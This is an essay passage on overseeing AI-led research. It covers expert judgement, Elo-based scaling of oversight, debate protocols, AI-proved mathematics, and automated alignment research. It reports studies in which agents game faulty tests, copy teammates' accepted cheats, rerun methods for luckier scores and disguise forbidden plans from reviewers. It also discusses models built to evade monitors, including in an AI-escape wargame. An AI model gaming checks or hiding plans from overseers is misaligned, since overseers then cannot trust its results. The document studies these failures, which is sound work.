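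Judging is harder when the question is whether a choice is the best one. Suppose someone proposes a route through thirty towns. A driver can check that it is shorter than 2,000 km by adding up the distances. But to check that it is the shortest route, they would have to rule out all the others, which is about as hard as finding the shortest route themselves. An overseer choosing a research direction has this harder problem, because a project that would work may still be a worse use of a year than another. The overseer also has to forecast the results, because they can't be measured until someone has done the research.

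### A sociologist among physicists

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2016) describes how someone can understand a field without being able to work in it. He spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he could discuss the physics with them and make reasonable technical judgements. He calls this interactional expertise, and he calls the expertise of people who do the work contributory expertise. He thinks peer reviewers and managers of technical projects are in a similar position, and so are many overseers.

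*Walking the Talk*, a chapter of Collins and Evans's 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, presents experiments on this idea. In one, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the real physicist (UPI, *Faking it for physicists*, 2006).

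This is encouraging for overseers, since it suggests that someone can learn to talk sensibly about research they couldn't do. But it also means nine experts failed to distinguish a person who could do the physics from one who could only discuss it, so an AI's fluent case for an experiment is weak evidence that the AI understands the science.

The test also left out a large part of physics. *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of the book, points out that the rules barred mathematical questions, although an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that mathematics was central to his work. The reviewer would rather have a technical paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who had learned the specialists' language.

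Collins repeated the test in 2015 with eight new questions. Three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work, and Collins himself answered them. Several groups then marked the answers in random order. Each answer could earn up to four points, so the maximum score was 32.

| Who marked the answers | Marks for gravitational-wave physicists | For astronomers | For social scientists | For Collins |
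|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 | 17 | 25 |
| Collins | 23 | 13 | 11 | 28 |
| Two social scientists who knew his work | 27 | 23 | 20 | 27 |
| Two physicists from other fields | 22 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

The specialists gave each other ten points more than they gave the social scientists. Collins, who couldn't do the physics, separated the two groups by twelve points, but the two physicists from other fields separated them by only four, and one of these physicists marked almost at random. So on questions like these, years of contact with the field helped a judge more than general training in physics did. The groups were tiny, however, and the questions were about things that specialists already knew, whereas a judge of frontier research has to assess untested ideas.

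Collins also found that his judgement had gone out of date. He marked the physicists down on a question about why one might build a detector underground, because he thought the main reason was to escape changes in air density caused by wind. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered more. He missed the change because he was spending less time with them. If AI speeds up a field, its overseers could fall behind within months.

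Experts also rely on who is making a claim. In 1996 Joe Weber, a pioneer of gravitational-wave detection whose earlier detections other physicists no longer believed, published a paper that looked respectable. The sociologist Harry Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it. Overseers could similarly use an AI's past record to decide how much attention its proposals deserve, but they would have to be careful after each round of training, because the new version may not deserve the old one's reputation.

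### How success falls as the gap grows

Collins was a weaker physicist than the people he judged, but nobody has measured by how much. With AI models, researchers can vary the gap and see what happens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this using Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The overseer's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

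where E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the rating of the AI that is trying to evade oversight. If the ratings are equal, p is 50%. If the overseer is 400 points behind, the power of ten is 10 and p is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points behind, it is 1/101, or about 1%.

These figures are for an even contest, but oversight can favour one side. If judging is much easier than doing, a weaker model can have a higher rating for overseeing than a stronger model has for evading. Engels and colleagues therefore had models of different strengths play both sides of four games and gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and evading. They compared these with the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

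Which side gained more from greater ability depended on the game. In debate, where the overseer judges between two models arguing for opposite answers, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters gained almost nothing. When the overseer had to find hidden behaviour in a computer program, greater ability helped the side trying to evade detection a lot but helped the overseer little. An advantage the judge has at today's level of ability may therefore grow or disappear as both sides improve.

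One proposal for overseeing a much stronger model is to use a chain of checks. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, and if that model passes, it checks the next. Every check has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances for each link. A chain can increase an advantage that judges already have, but it can't create one. In an even contest, a single check across a 400-point gap succeeds about 9% of the time. Two checks across 200 points each succeed about 24% of the time, so both succeed only about 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 400-point advantage over an equally able model, the single check succeeds half the time and the chain of two succeeds about 58% of the time.

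Engels and colleagues used the ratings to predict how well the best chain would do at a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
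| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

All four predicted success rates are low, and they fall further as the gap widens. Debate's is much higher than the others, but a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin.

These figures are not predictions about research. The evading models were instructed to evade, whereas a research AI might make honest proposals that are merely difficult to follow. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people like, so it is hard to say what a 400-point gap would mean in a laboratory. The calculation also assumes that neither side reaches a ceiling, but Engels and colleagues found one in a simple counting game, where extra ability stopped helping once models had discovered the perfect strategy. Proof checking has a similar ceiling for the judge, because a program that checks proofs correctly doesn't become less reliable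 when a cleverer AI writes the proof.

### Judging research in parts

If nobody can judge a whole piece of research, several people might each judge a small part of it. Ought (2020) tried this with film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. Ought accepted the claim only if every step passed.

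There were 24 true claims and 25 false ones. Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. When they judged arguments averaging about four steps, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and only 1 of the false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and some other rules gave an accuracy of 59% or 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so small changes in the rules had large effects.

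Judges accepted some false claims because they couldn't see the information that would have exposed the problem. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation was enough to show this. The narrow test plan for the car sensor would be hard to catch for the same reason.

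Requiring every step to pass also makes a sound argument more likely to be rejected the longer it is. If judges wrongly reject 5% of valid steps, a sound four-step argument passes about 81% of the time, but a fifty-step one passes only about 8%. Having more people judge each step would reduce these mistakes, provided they didn't all make the same ones.

Debate could avoid much of this work. Two AIs argue for different answers, and each tries to find the weakest point in the other's argument, so the human judge may have to examine only one small claim. This works only if the honest AI can find the weak point. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests with human debaters and judges, mostly using physics problems. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, but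 could only say that each step had a small chance of being the faulty one.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Mathematicians can prove that it has prime factors smaller than itself, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent can't reliably tell which without being able to find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge for long. But for every physics question they were studying, they could construct a dishonest argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one by its form.

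Checking steps at random doesn't solve the problem. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, someone who checks 50 of them has a 5% chance of finding the error. If 100 are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or if it would take many errors to make its conclusion false. They think many important decisions can't be justified by either type of argument.

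This would exclude a lot of expert knowledge. An engineer who has worked with lasers for thirty years may be right to be 90% sure that a design will overheat, without being able to break the reasons into steps that a layperson could check. An explanation written for a layperson might also be so long, and so different from how the engineer thinks, that the engineer couldn't be sure it was free of errors. An AI with its own ways of thinking about lasers could have the same difficulty explaining its reasoning to the engineer.

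In 2025, a group that included Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, offered a reply called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part is to be true, and doesn't have to find the error. The prover must then argue that the estimates are too high or too low. In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator could say that it is unsure about both halves of the argument. The dishonest prover would then need to know roughly where the factors are to show that an estimate was wrong, so it would no longer benefit from nobody knowing them.

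The honest side is guaranteed a workable strategy only if the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in the estimates. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps fails this condition. If the estimator gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right and treats the steps as independent, it gives the whole proof only a 37% chance, and the prover may be unable to show that 99.9% was slightly too low. The protocol makes judges less likely to accept a bad argument, but they might still reject a good one. That matters a great deal in frontier research, where the rejected argument could be the case for a discovery. The guarantee is also only theoretical so far, and training AIs this way might be expensive.

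### When judging is possible but too expensive

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argued in 2024 that people discussing scalable oversight focus too much on AI actions that nobody could ever understand. He thinks a more common problem will be that an AI takes far too many actions for people to understand them all, even though they could understand any one of them given enough time. He expects this to be especially true of the first AIs that could transform society, which may not be much smarter than people.

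Suppose an AI makes 2,000 changes to a large program each month, and an engineer needs a week to understand one of them fully. Reviewing them all would take about 500 engineers. If an AI assistant that explained the code and ran extra tests cut the time to two hours per change, 25 engineers could do it. The assistant would make oversight affordable, although the engineers could have understood each change without it.

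On this view, developers have to decide how much to spend on judging each action, and that amount determines which faults they will miss. They can spend more on the actions that could do the most harm. Shlegeris also distinguishes having too few verdicts from getting them too late. More reviewers can solve the first problem, but if each review takes a week, an AI that needs the verdict to continue still has to wait that long.

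If judging one step would take more resources than the entire project, it is impossible in practice. But the argument still weakens the case for expecting a sudden limit to what people can approve. While AI is only moderately more capable than its overseers, they can probably improve their oversight by putting more resources into it.

Money helps less when the difficulty is forecasting. An engineer who studies a code change for a week will usually find out whether it works, but a scientist could spend the same time on a proposed experiment, understand it completely, and still not know whether it will produce anything useful.

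### How well experts and AI models judge proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some direct evidence on this kind of judgement. It tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their scores in pairs and then revised them. From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher clearly preferred one proposal to the other. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

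Even the 60% is close to what guessing could produce. A model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, and if all 19 models in the test had been guessing, the best would typically have scored about 60%. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason, which suggests some skill. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If the 60% and 69% come from the same version of the test, it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs.

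The likely reason is that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, although their instructions included the researchers' advice not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed models' estimates by up to 25 points. Some models did better after seeing examples of the researchers' preferences, but they often used the examples to work out which techniques each researcher liked. An AI trained on an overseer's approval could learn the same shortcut.

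Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of carrying out tasks independently. Doing well on those tests evidently doesn't ensure that a model will share experts' opinions of research proposals. For now, overseers have little reason to let an AI assistant judge proposals for them.

But a model's choice isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from the experts', because nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better. The 77% measures only how often experts agree. Baig and colleagues compared the preference of the researcher who supplied each answer with scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. In many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the comparison used scores from different people. In the 50 pairs where one outside researcher had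 scored both, agreement was 83%.

Both figures cover only unusually clear cases, in which the researcher who supplied the answer was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. When Baig and colleagues compared all the researchers' first opinions of proposals written for the same question, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help, since researchers agreed with people outside the discussion 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only when the researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, which was true of fewer than one in five comparisons.

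The researchers' 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.3 between their scores and the proposals' true values, if each score is the true value plus an independent error and both follow bell curves. An overseer with that accuracy would lose most of the benefit of choosing from a million proposals. With so few comparisons, the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 0.5. It would also be lower if the researchers shared prejudices, because they would then agree more often without being right more often. But Baig and colleagues had already used Claude to filter out weaker proposals, and experts would probably agree more about a less carefully selected set.

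The researchers also had little time. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. An overseer deciding how to spend the next year would take much longer. Another way to test judgement is to compare it with what happened later. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gather citations fastest, and the models did badly. But *TastyBench* also suggests that citations are a flawed measure of good research.

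More time would remove some of the disagreement. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to someone not knowing about earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. Careful reading can't settle the last two kinds. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements about facts, but only after the overseer has decided.

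## What AI-led research in 2025 and 2026 shows about the need for step-by-step supervision

When a result takes few resources to produce and is easy to check, an overseer can let the AI try a proposal and look at the result, without having to predict whether the proposal will work. People supervised much of the best-known AI-led research of 2025 and 2026 this way, and how well it worked depended on the field.

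Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a precise score, such as how accurately a model predicts text from the internet. Ordinary empirical science also raises vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth running and what its results mean, but further experiments often settle them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and predictions about the distant future, people think and argue without getting to see the answer. Carlsmith thinks people have judged science fairly well because they could use experiments or formal methods, but have judged conceptual work much less well.

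Carlsmith groups mathematics with the sciences, but finding a formal proof is now closer to raising a score, because a computer can check whether the proof is correct. Deciding which theorems are worth proving is closer to conceptual work.

### Proofs that a program can check

In 2025, AI was mostly a useful assistant to mathematicians. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes cases in which programs proposed a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with little human help, but no single result was a major breakthrough. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), people substantially improved on the result within weeks.

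By the autumn, results were arriving much faster. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI models and people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

Many of the results came out on 6 October, when OpenAI published papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems to try. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which are often easy to recognise once someone has found them. The paper estimates very roughly that a typical result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost as much, OpenAI could have tried all 4,000 problems for between $400,000 and $4 million. At these prices, there is little point in paying an expert to pick out the promising attempts.

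Five results from that autumn show how people checked the work. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Treating each whole number x as having a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to n. Under the hypothesis, the true number differs from this estimate by not much more than √n.

VP ≠ VNP compares two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A computer can calculate the determinant of a large grid with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. For the permanent, the number of operations needed grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

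The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is infeasible. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture rules out one type of dramatic advantage for quantum computers. The fifth result is a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, such as the cheapest set of cables connecting every town in a region, in time proportional to the size of the network.

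The table follows accounts by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who posed one of the conjectures with Andris Ambainis.

| Result | What produced the main ideas | Who or what checked it | When people understood it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | An OpenAI model | Lean | Almost nobody had a day after its release |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | A Claude model, in a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence | Lean and human experts | Experts had written an explanation within days of the announcement |
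| Riemann hypothesis | Claude models, working with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Lean | Probably years from now |
| VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, in two proofs | Lean | Aaronson had a rough idea of the methods after a day |
| Spanning-tree algorithm | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | The paper's three human authors | Before they published it |

To use Lean, someone writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. The kernel, a small part of the program, then checks whether each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any line doesn't. The result doesn't depend on whether the proof's ideas looked promising beforehand. An overseer approving each line in advance would add almost nothing to our confidence that the theorem is true.

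People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Suppose a conjecture is about every number with a certain property, and a mistake in the definition means that no number has it. Lean would accept a trivial proof, because any claim about every member of an empty set is true. This check is usually much shorter than checking the proof. One of OpenAI's October results, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page paper but a nine-line formal statement. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the October results came with complete Lean proofs, but that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

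Bugs in Lean's kernel once allowed proofs that 0 = 1. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining weaknesses. But he reports that by 20 November nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean proof, while several results without one had failed.

None of this conflicts with MONA, because with Lean the largest step an overseer can evaluate accurately could be a whole proof. Overseers might still want to restrict what the AI does while it works, such as which computers it can use, for reasons unrelated to whether the proof is correct.

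### Understanding takes longer than checking

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, someone reading it full-time would need about 25 years. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas themselves.

The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is much shorter but also hard to follow. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes messages from Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. On the day of the release, she found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. It relies on a bizarre new type of code (a way of representing information), whose recursive construction she compared to something made by aliens. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code.

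This partly supports Byrnes's claim that approval would exclude valuable steps. If Moshkovitz had been approving the AI's steps, she might well have sent it back to the natural code, which could have led to a better proof or to none. She had difficulty with the paper partly because the idea was strange, but also because the paper cited irrelevant work and used earlier results without explaining why known obstacles didn't apply. When she asked OpenAI's Astra model what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, it gave a sensible answer by combining claims scattered throughout the paper. An AI that had to convince an overseer would have had more reason to write clearly.

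Other proofs were easier for people to follow. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his own favourite tricks in two of OpenAI's October solutions, to problems that seemed unrelated. The AI's advantage here was probably breadth, since it applied a known technique where few people would have thought to try it. An expert in that technique could judge such a step quite well, if the overseer knew whom to ask.

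The Aaronson-Ambainis proof also suggests that AI's advantage is mainly speed. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) thinks people would very likely have found a proof within some more years. By then, four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an explanation of the AI's proof, although Aaronson had not yet understood it himself.

The AI models' proofs of VP ≠ VNP took a more direct route than geometric complexity theory, an established research programme that had aimed at a closely related result. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that neither proof uses it. An overseer who judged proposals by their fit with that programme would have scored both proofs poorly, though an overseer from outside it might not have.

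In the spanning-tree paper, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song write that AI generated the main ideas with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the argument carefully, simplified it and made it clearer. This required them to understand the whole argument, but not to approve each idea before the AI pursued it.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI had made it much easier to solve important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that authors who do this may be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. Each author can now submit at most five papers, which the organisers post publicly under the authors' names. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk. According to the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a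 poor talk alone.

The rules reflect the organisers' fears and don't measure how many authors fail to understand their work. But conferences had little reason to test authors' understanding when finding a proof usually required it. The rise in submissions adds to the problem. STOC lists 1,665 for 2027, up from about 800 at each of the two previous conferences. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would read about 50.

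A theorem is true whether or not people understand it, but their understanding affects what they can do next. In an update to his October post, Aaronson expects the new ideas to have practical uses if people understand them, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well. In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer compare AI to aliens who arrive already knowing what our scientists hope to discover. They think people might take generations to learn it all. If overseers fall that far behind, they will also be worse at judging proposals in fields without a proof checker.

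### Who chooses the question

In most of these cases, the AI worked on problems that people had posed and already considered important. Anyone can invent more problems, but the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) argues that nearly all of them, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of pi, would teach us nothing. Good problems could become scarce as AI solves them.

An AI can propose its own conjectures, but a proof checker can't test whether they are worth proving. A program can check an answer only after someone has stated the problem formally. Left to Solve, a website where people set AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems, but only 1,939 of them, about 3%, are stated in Lean, a formal proof language.

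In *The End of Mathematics*, Daniel Litt (2026) imagines a future in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is far better than people at mathematics. He doesn't predict this, but the scenario illustrates how the number of correct papers could grow without progress. An overseer choosing questions still has to predict which ones will turn out to be valuable, and a proof checker like Lean doesn't help with that.

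### Proteins and the biology laboratory

When experiments are cheap enough, they can also replace forecasts. For example, an AI could design new proteins to attach to a particular target, and a laboratory could quickly test whether each one does.

A laboratory can measure whether a protein binds without understanding why. If each design has an independent 10% chance of binding, testing twenty gives an 88% chance that at least one binds. An overseer who couldn't tell good designs from bad ones would therefore do little harm by rejecting half of them at random, as long as the laboratory tested enough of the others. Rejecting everything unfamiliar could do much more harm if the unfamiliar designs were the ones that worked.

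Binding is only an early test, however. A protein meant as a drug must also be safe and help patients, and finding that out takes far longer and costs far more. A 10% success rate is easy to accept in laboratory tests but would be very expensive in large clinical trials, so the overseer's forecasts matter more at each later stage. Some experiments also need approval because they could be dangerous, even if they are cheap.

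A test of the final product can also miss what an agent did along the way. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They say that overseers of AI agents have to know what the system can and can't do, see enough of its actions, be able to control it, and step in before small mistakes become serious. The risks include altered data, deleted files and wasted resources.

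Suppose an agent deletes forty measurements because it takes them for errors. The protein it designs next might still bind, so the test wouldn't reveal the deletion, but every later study that used the data would be slightly wrong. An overseer could prevent this by requiring approval for deletions, or by keeping copies and reviewing the changes each week. Passi and Singh's four requirements allow either arrangement, and they don't require someone to judge whether each analysis is scientifically promising. Carlsmith describes a similar possibility, in which automated research continues while people evaluate it and intervene only when they find a problem.

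Passi and Singh also argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should share responsibility for oversight with the user. That seems right, because a biologist can't step in early if the software doesn't show what the agent is doing. Their study describes what oversight requires but doesn't estimate how much it reduces research output.

### Alignment research with a score

Alignment research includes all three of Carlsmith's types. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a part of it, faults that public tests can measure. AI agents tried to make small open models less prone to ten such faults, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour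 and shared their results.

The scoring made it harder to succeed by improving on only one test. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated the fraction of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that a method closed. They then combined these n fractions using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of their product. A method that closed 50%, 50% and 0% of the gap on three tests would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero. The best methods also improved every model's score on another test that the agents never saw.

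For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the AI. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score.

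The agents' advantage seems to have come mainly from trying many things quickly. Most of their ideas were close to existing research. For example, 98% of the methods for stopping the model from giving in to users trained it on better answers that it had produced itself, an extension of a known approach. A human overseer could probably have understood almost all of these proposals. But reading 150 of them at an hour each would take nearly four working weeks, while the whole search took two days.

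Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one, and the results were about the same. They conclude that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Starting from a human idea did not measurably worsen the results either, although the agents were free to abandon it.

The agents did need approval for each method before they could run it. One AI monitor checked that the code followed three rules, including a ban on using any test data. Another compared the code with a short paper in which the agent had to describe the method before seeing any results. Like Claude Code's automated check, the monitors enforced rules and did not judge whether a method was promising. Ideas were judged by their results.

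This arrangement worked fairly well. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%, and none of these produced a method they reported as the best. In 26 of the 39, the agent ran the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. These are only the cases the monitors found, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

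A weaker AI can also judge well enough to help align a stronger one when it can measure the results. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found training data that raised an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, close to the released model's 72%. But the audit covers only those ten faults, and the agents can't measure progress on a fault that is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it.

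### How cheating spreads when only the result counts

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents running six leading models did tasks with an automated check that they could pass by cheating. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), these were programming tasks with a faulty test. The agents had instructions not to get around the fault, but they could report it. They could also see a shared record of their teammates' work.

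| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, and a statement that work passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| A new problem, after seeing an accepted cheat earlier | 70% |
| A new problem, after seeing an empty record earlier | 32% |

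The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But the gap between 4% and 94% is too large for differences between the experiments to explain. Seeing one successful cheat changed how most agents worked, and many kept working that way on a new problem.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection against copying. In experiments that changed only a cheat's label, most agents copied it even when it was labelled "rejected". Overseers should therefore remove any cheats they catch from the shared record, or check work before other agents can see it.

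Vaid started most of the experiments by planting a cheat, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins. The models also differed a lot. Newsroom America reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating in the large networks.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study shared their methods, code and scores in much the same way. In a small test on one fault, removing the forum where they posted their findings reduced the share of the gap they closed from 23% to 17%. Sharing work can therefore improve the results of a group of AI researchers, but it can also spread ways of cheating. Chen and colleagues' agents cheated far less often, perhaps because monitors read the code before each run and the scoring was harder to fool, but neither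 study tested this explanation.

A team that judges its AI only by results needs a test with no serious faults. The proof checker Lean comes close, so agents can copy one another's proofs with little risk to correctness. In programming or biology, tests usually miss something, and an agent that finds the gap may teach the others to exploit it. Checking each step before it enters the shared record would help in these fields, even if the overseer judged only whether the agent had cheated, not whether its idea was good.

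### Which fields bear on the dispute

Byrnes and MONA's inventors disagree about how much research ability an AI loses when training rewards its steps for looking promising to an overseer. Recent work in mathematics has little bearing on this disagreement. It shows that AI can now do frontier research without step-by-step approval, but MONA's inventors recommend their method for cases in which people can't trust the final result. None of the teams that produced these proofs reported comparing their AI with one that needed approval for its ideas. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is weak evidence that the loss could be large, because it is a single case and the evidence comes from an expert's first reaction to a badly written paper.

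The dispute doesn't arise over cheap laboratory tests or the ten measurable alignment faults for the same reason, as long as the score captures what people want. It begins when the score doesn't capture that, for example when a laboratory must choose which protein to take into a trial lasting years, or when a developer must decide whether training that improves ten scores has made a model safe. Someone then has to act on a forecast, however the AI was trained.

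Conceptual work depends most heavily on such forecasts. Carlsmith's examples in alignment include working out which dangers to prepare for and whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. No list of solved problems comparable to the one in mathematics appeared in this area in autumn 2026. The lack of a list is only weak evidence that AI is bad at such work, because people would have trouble recognising a solution. In *TASTE*, even experienced researchers often disagreed about which proposals were better.

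Carlsmith hopes that AI can first automate the empirical part of alignment research, including experiments on oversight methods, and that people can then use the best of those methods to judge conceptual work. The results on measurable faults make the first step look realistic. The second step requires methods that work on questions with known answers to also work on questions without them, which nobody can check directly.
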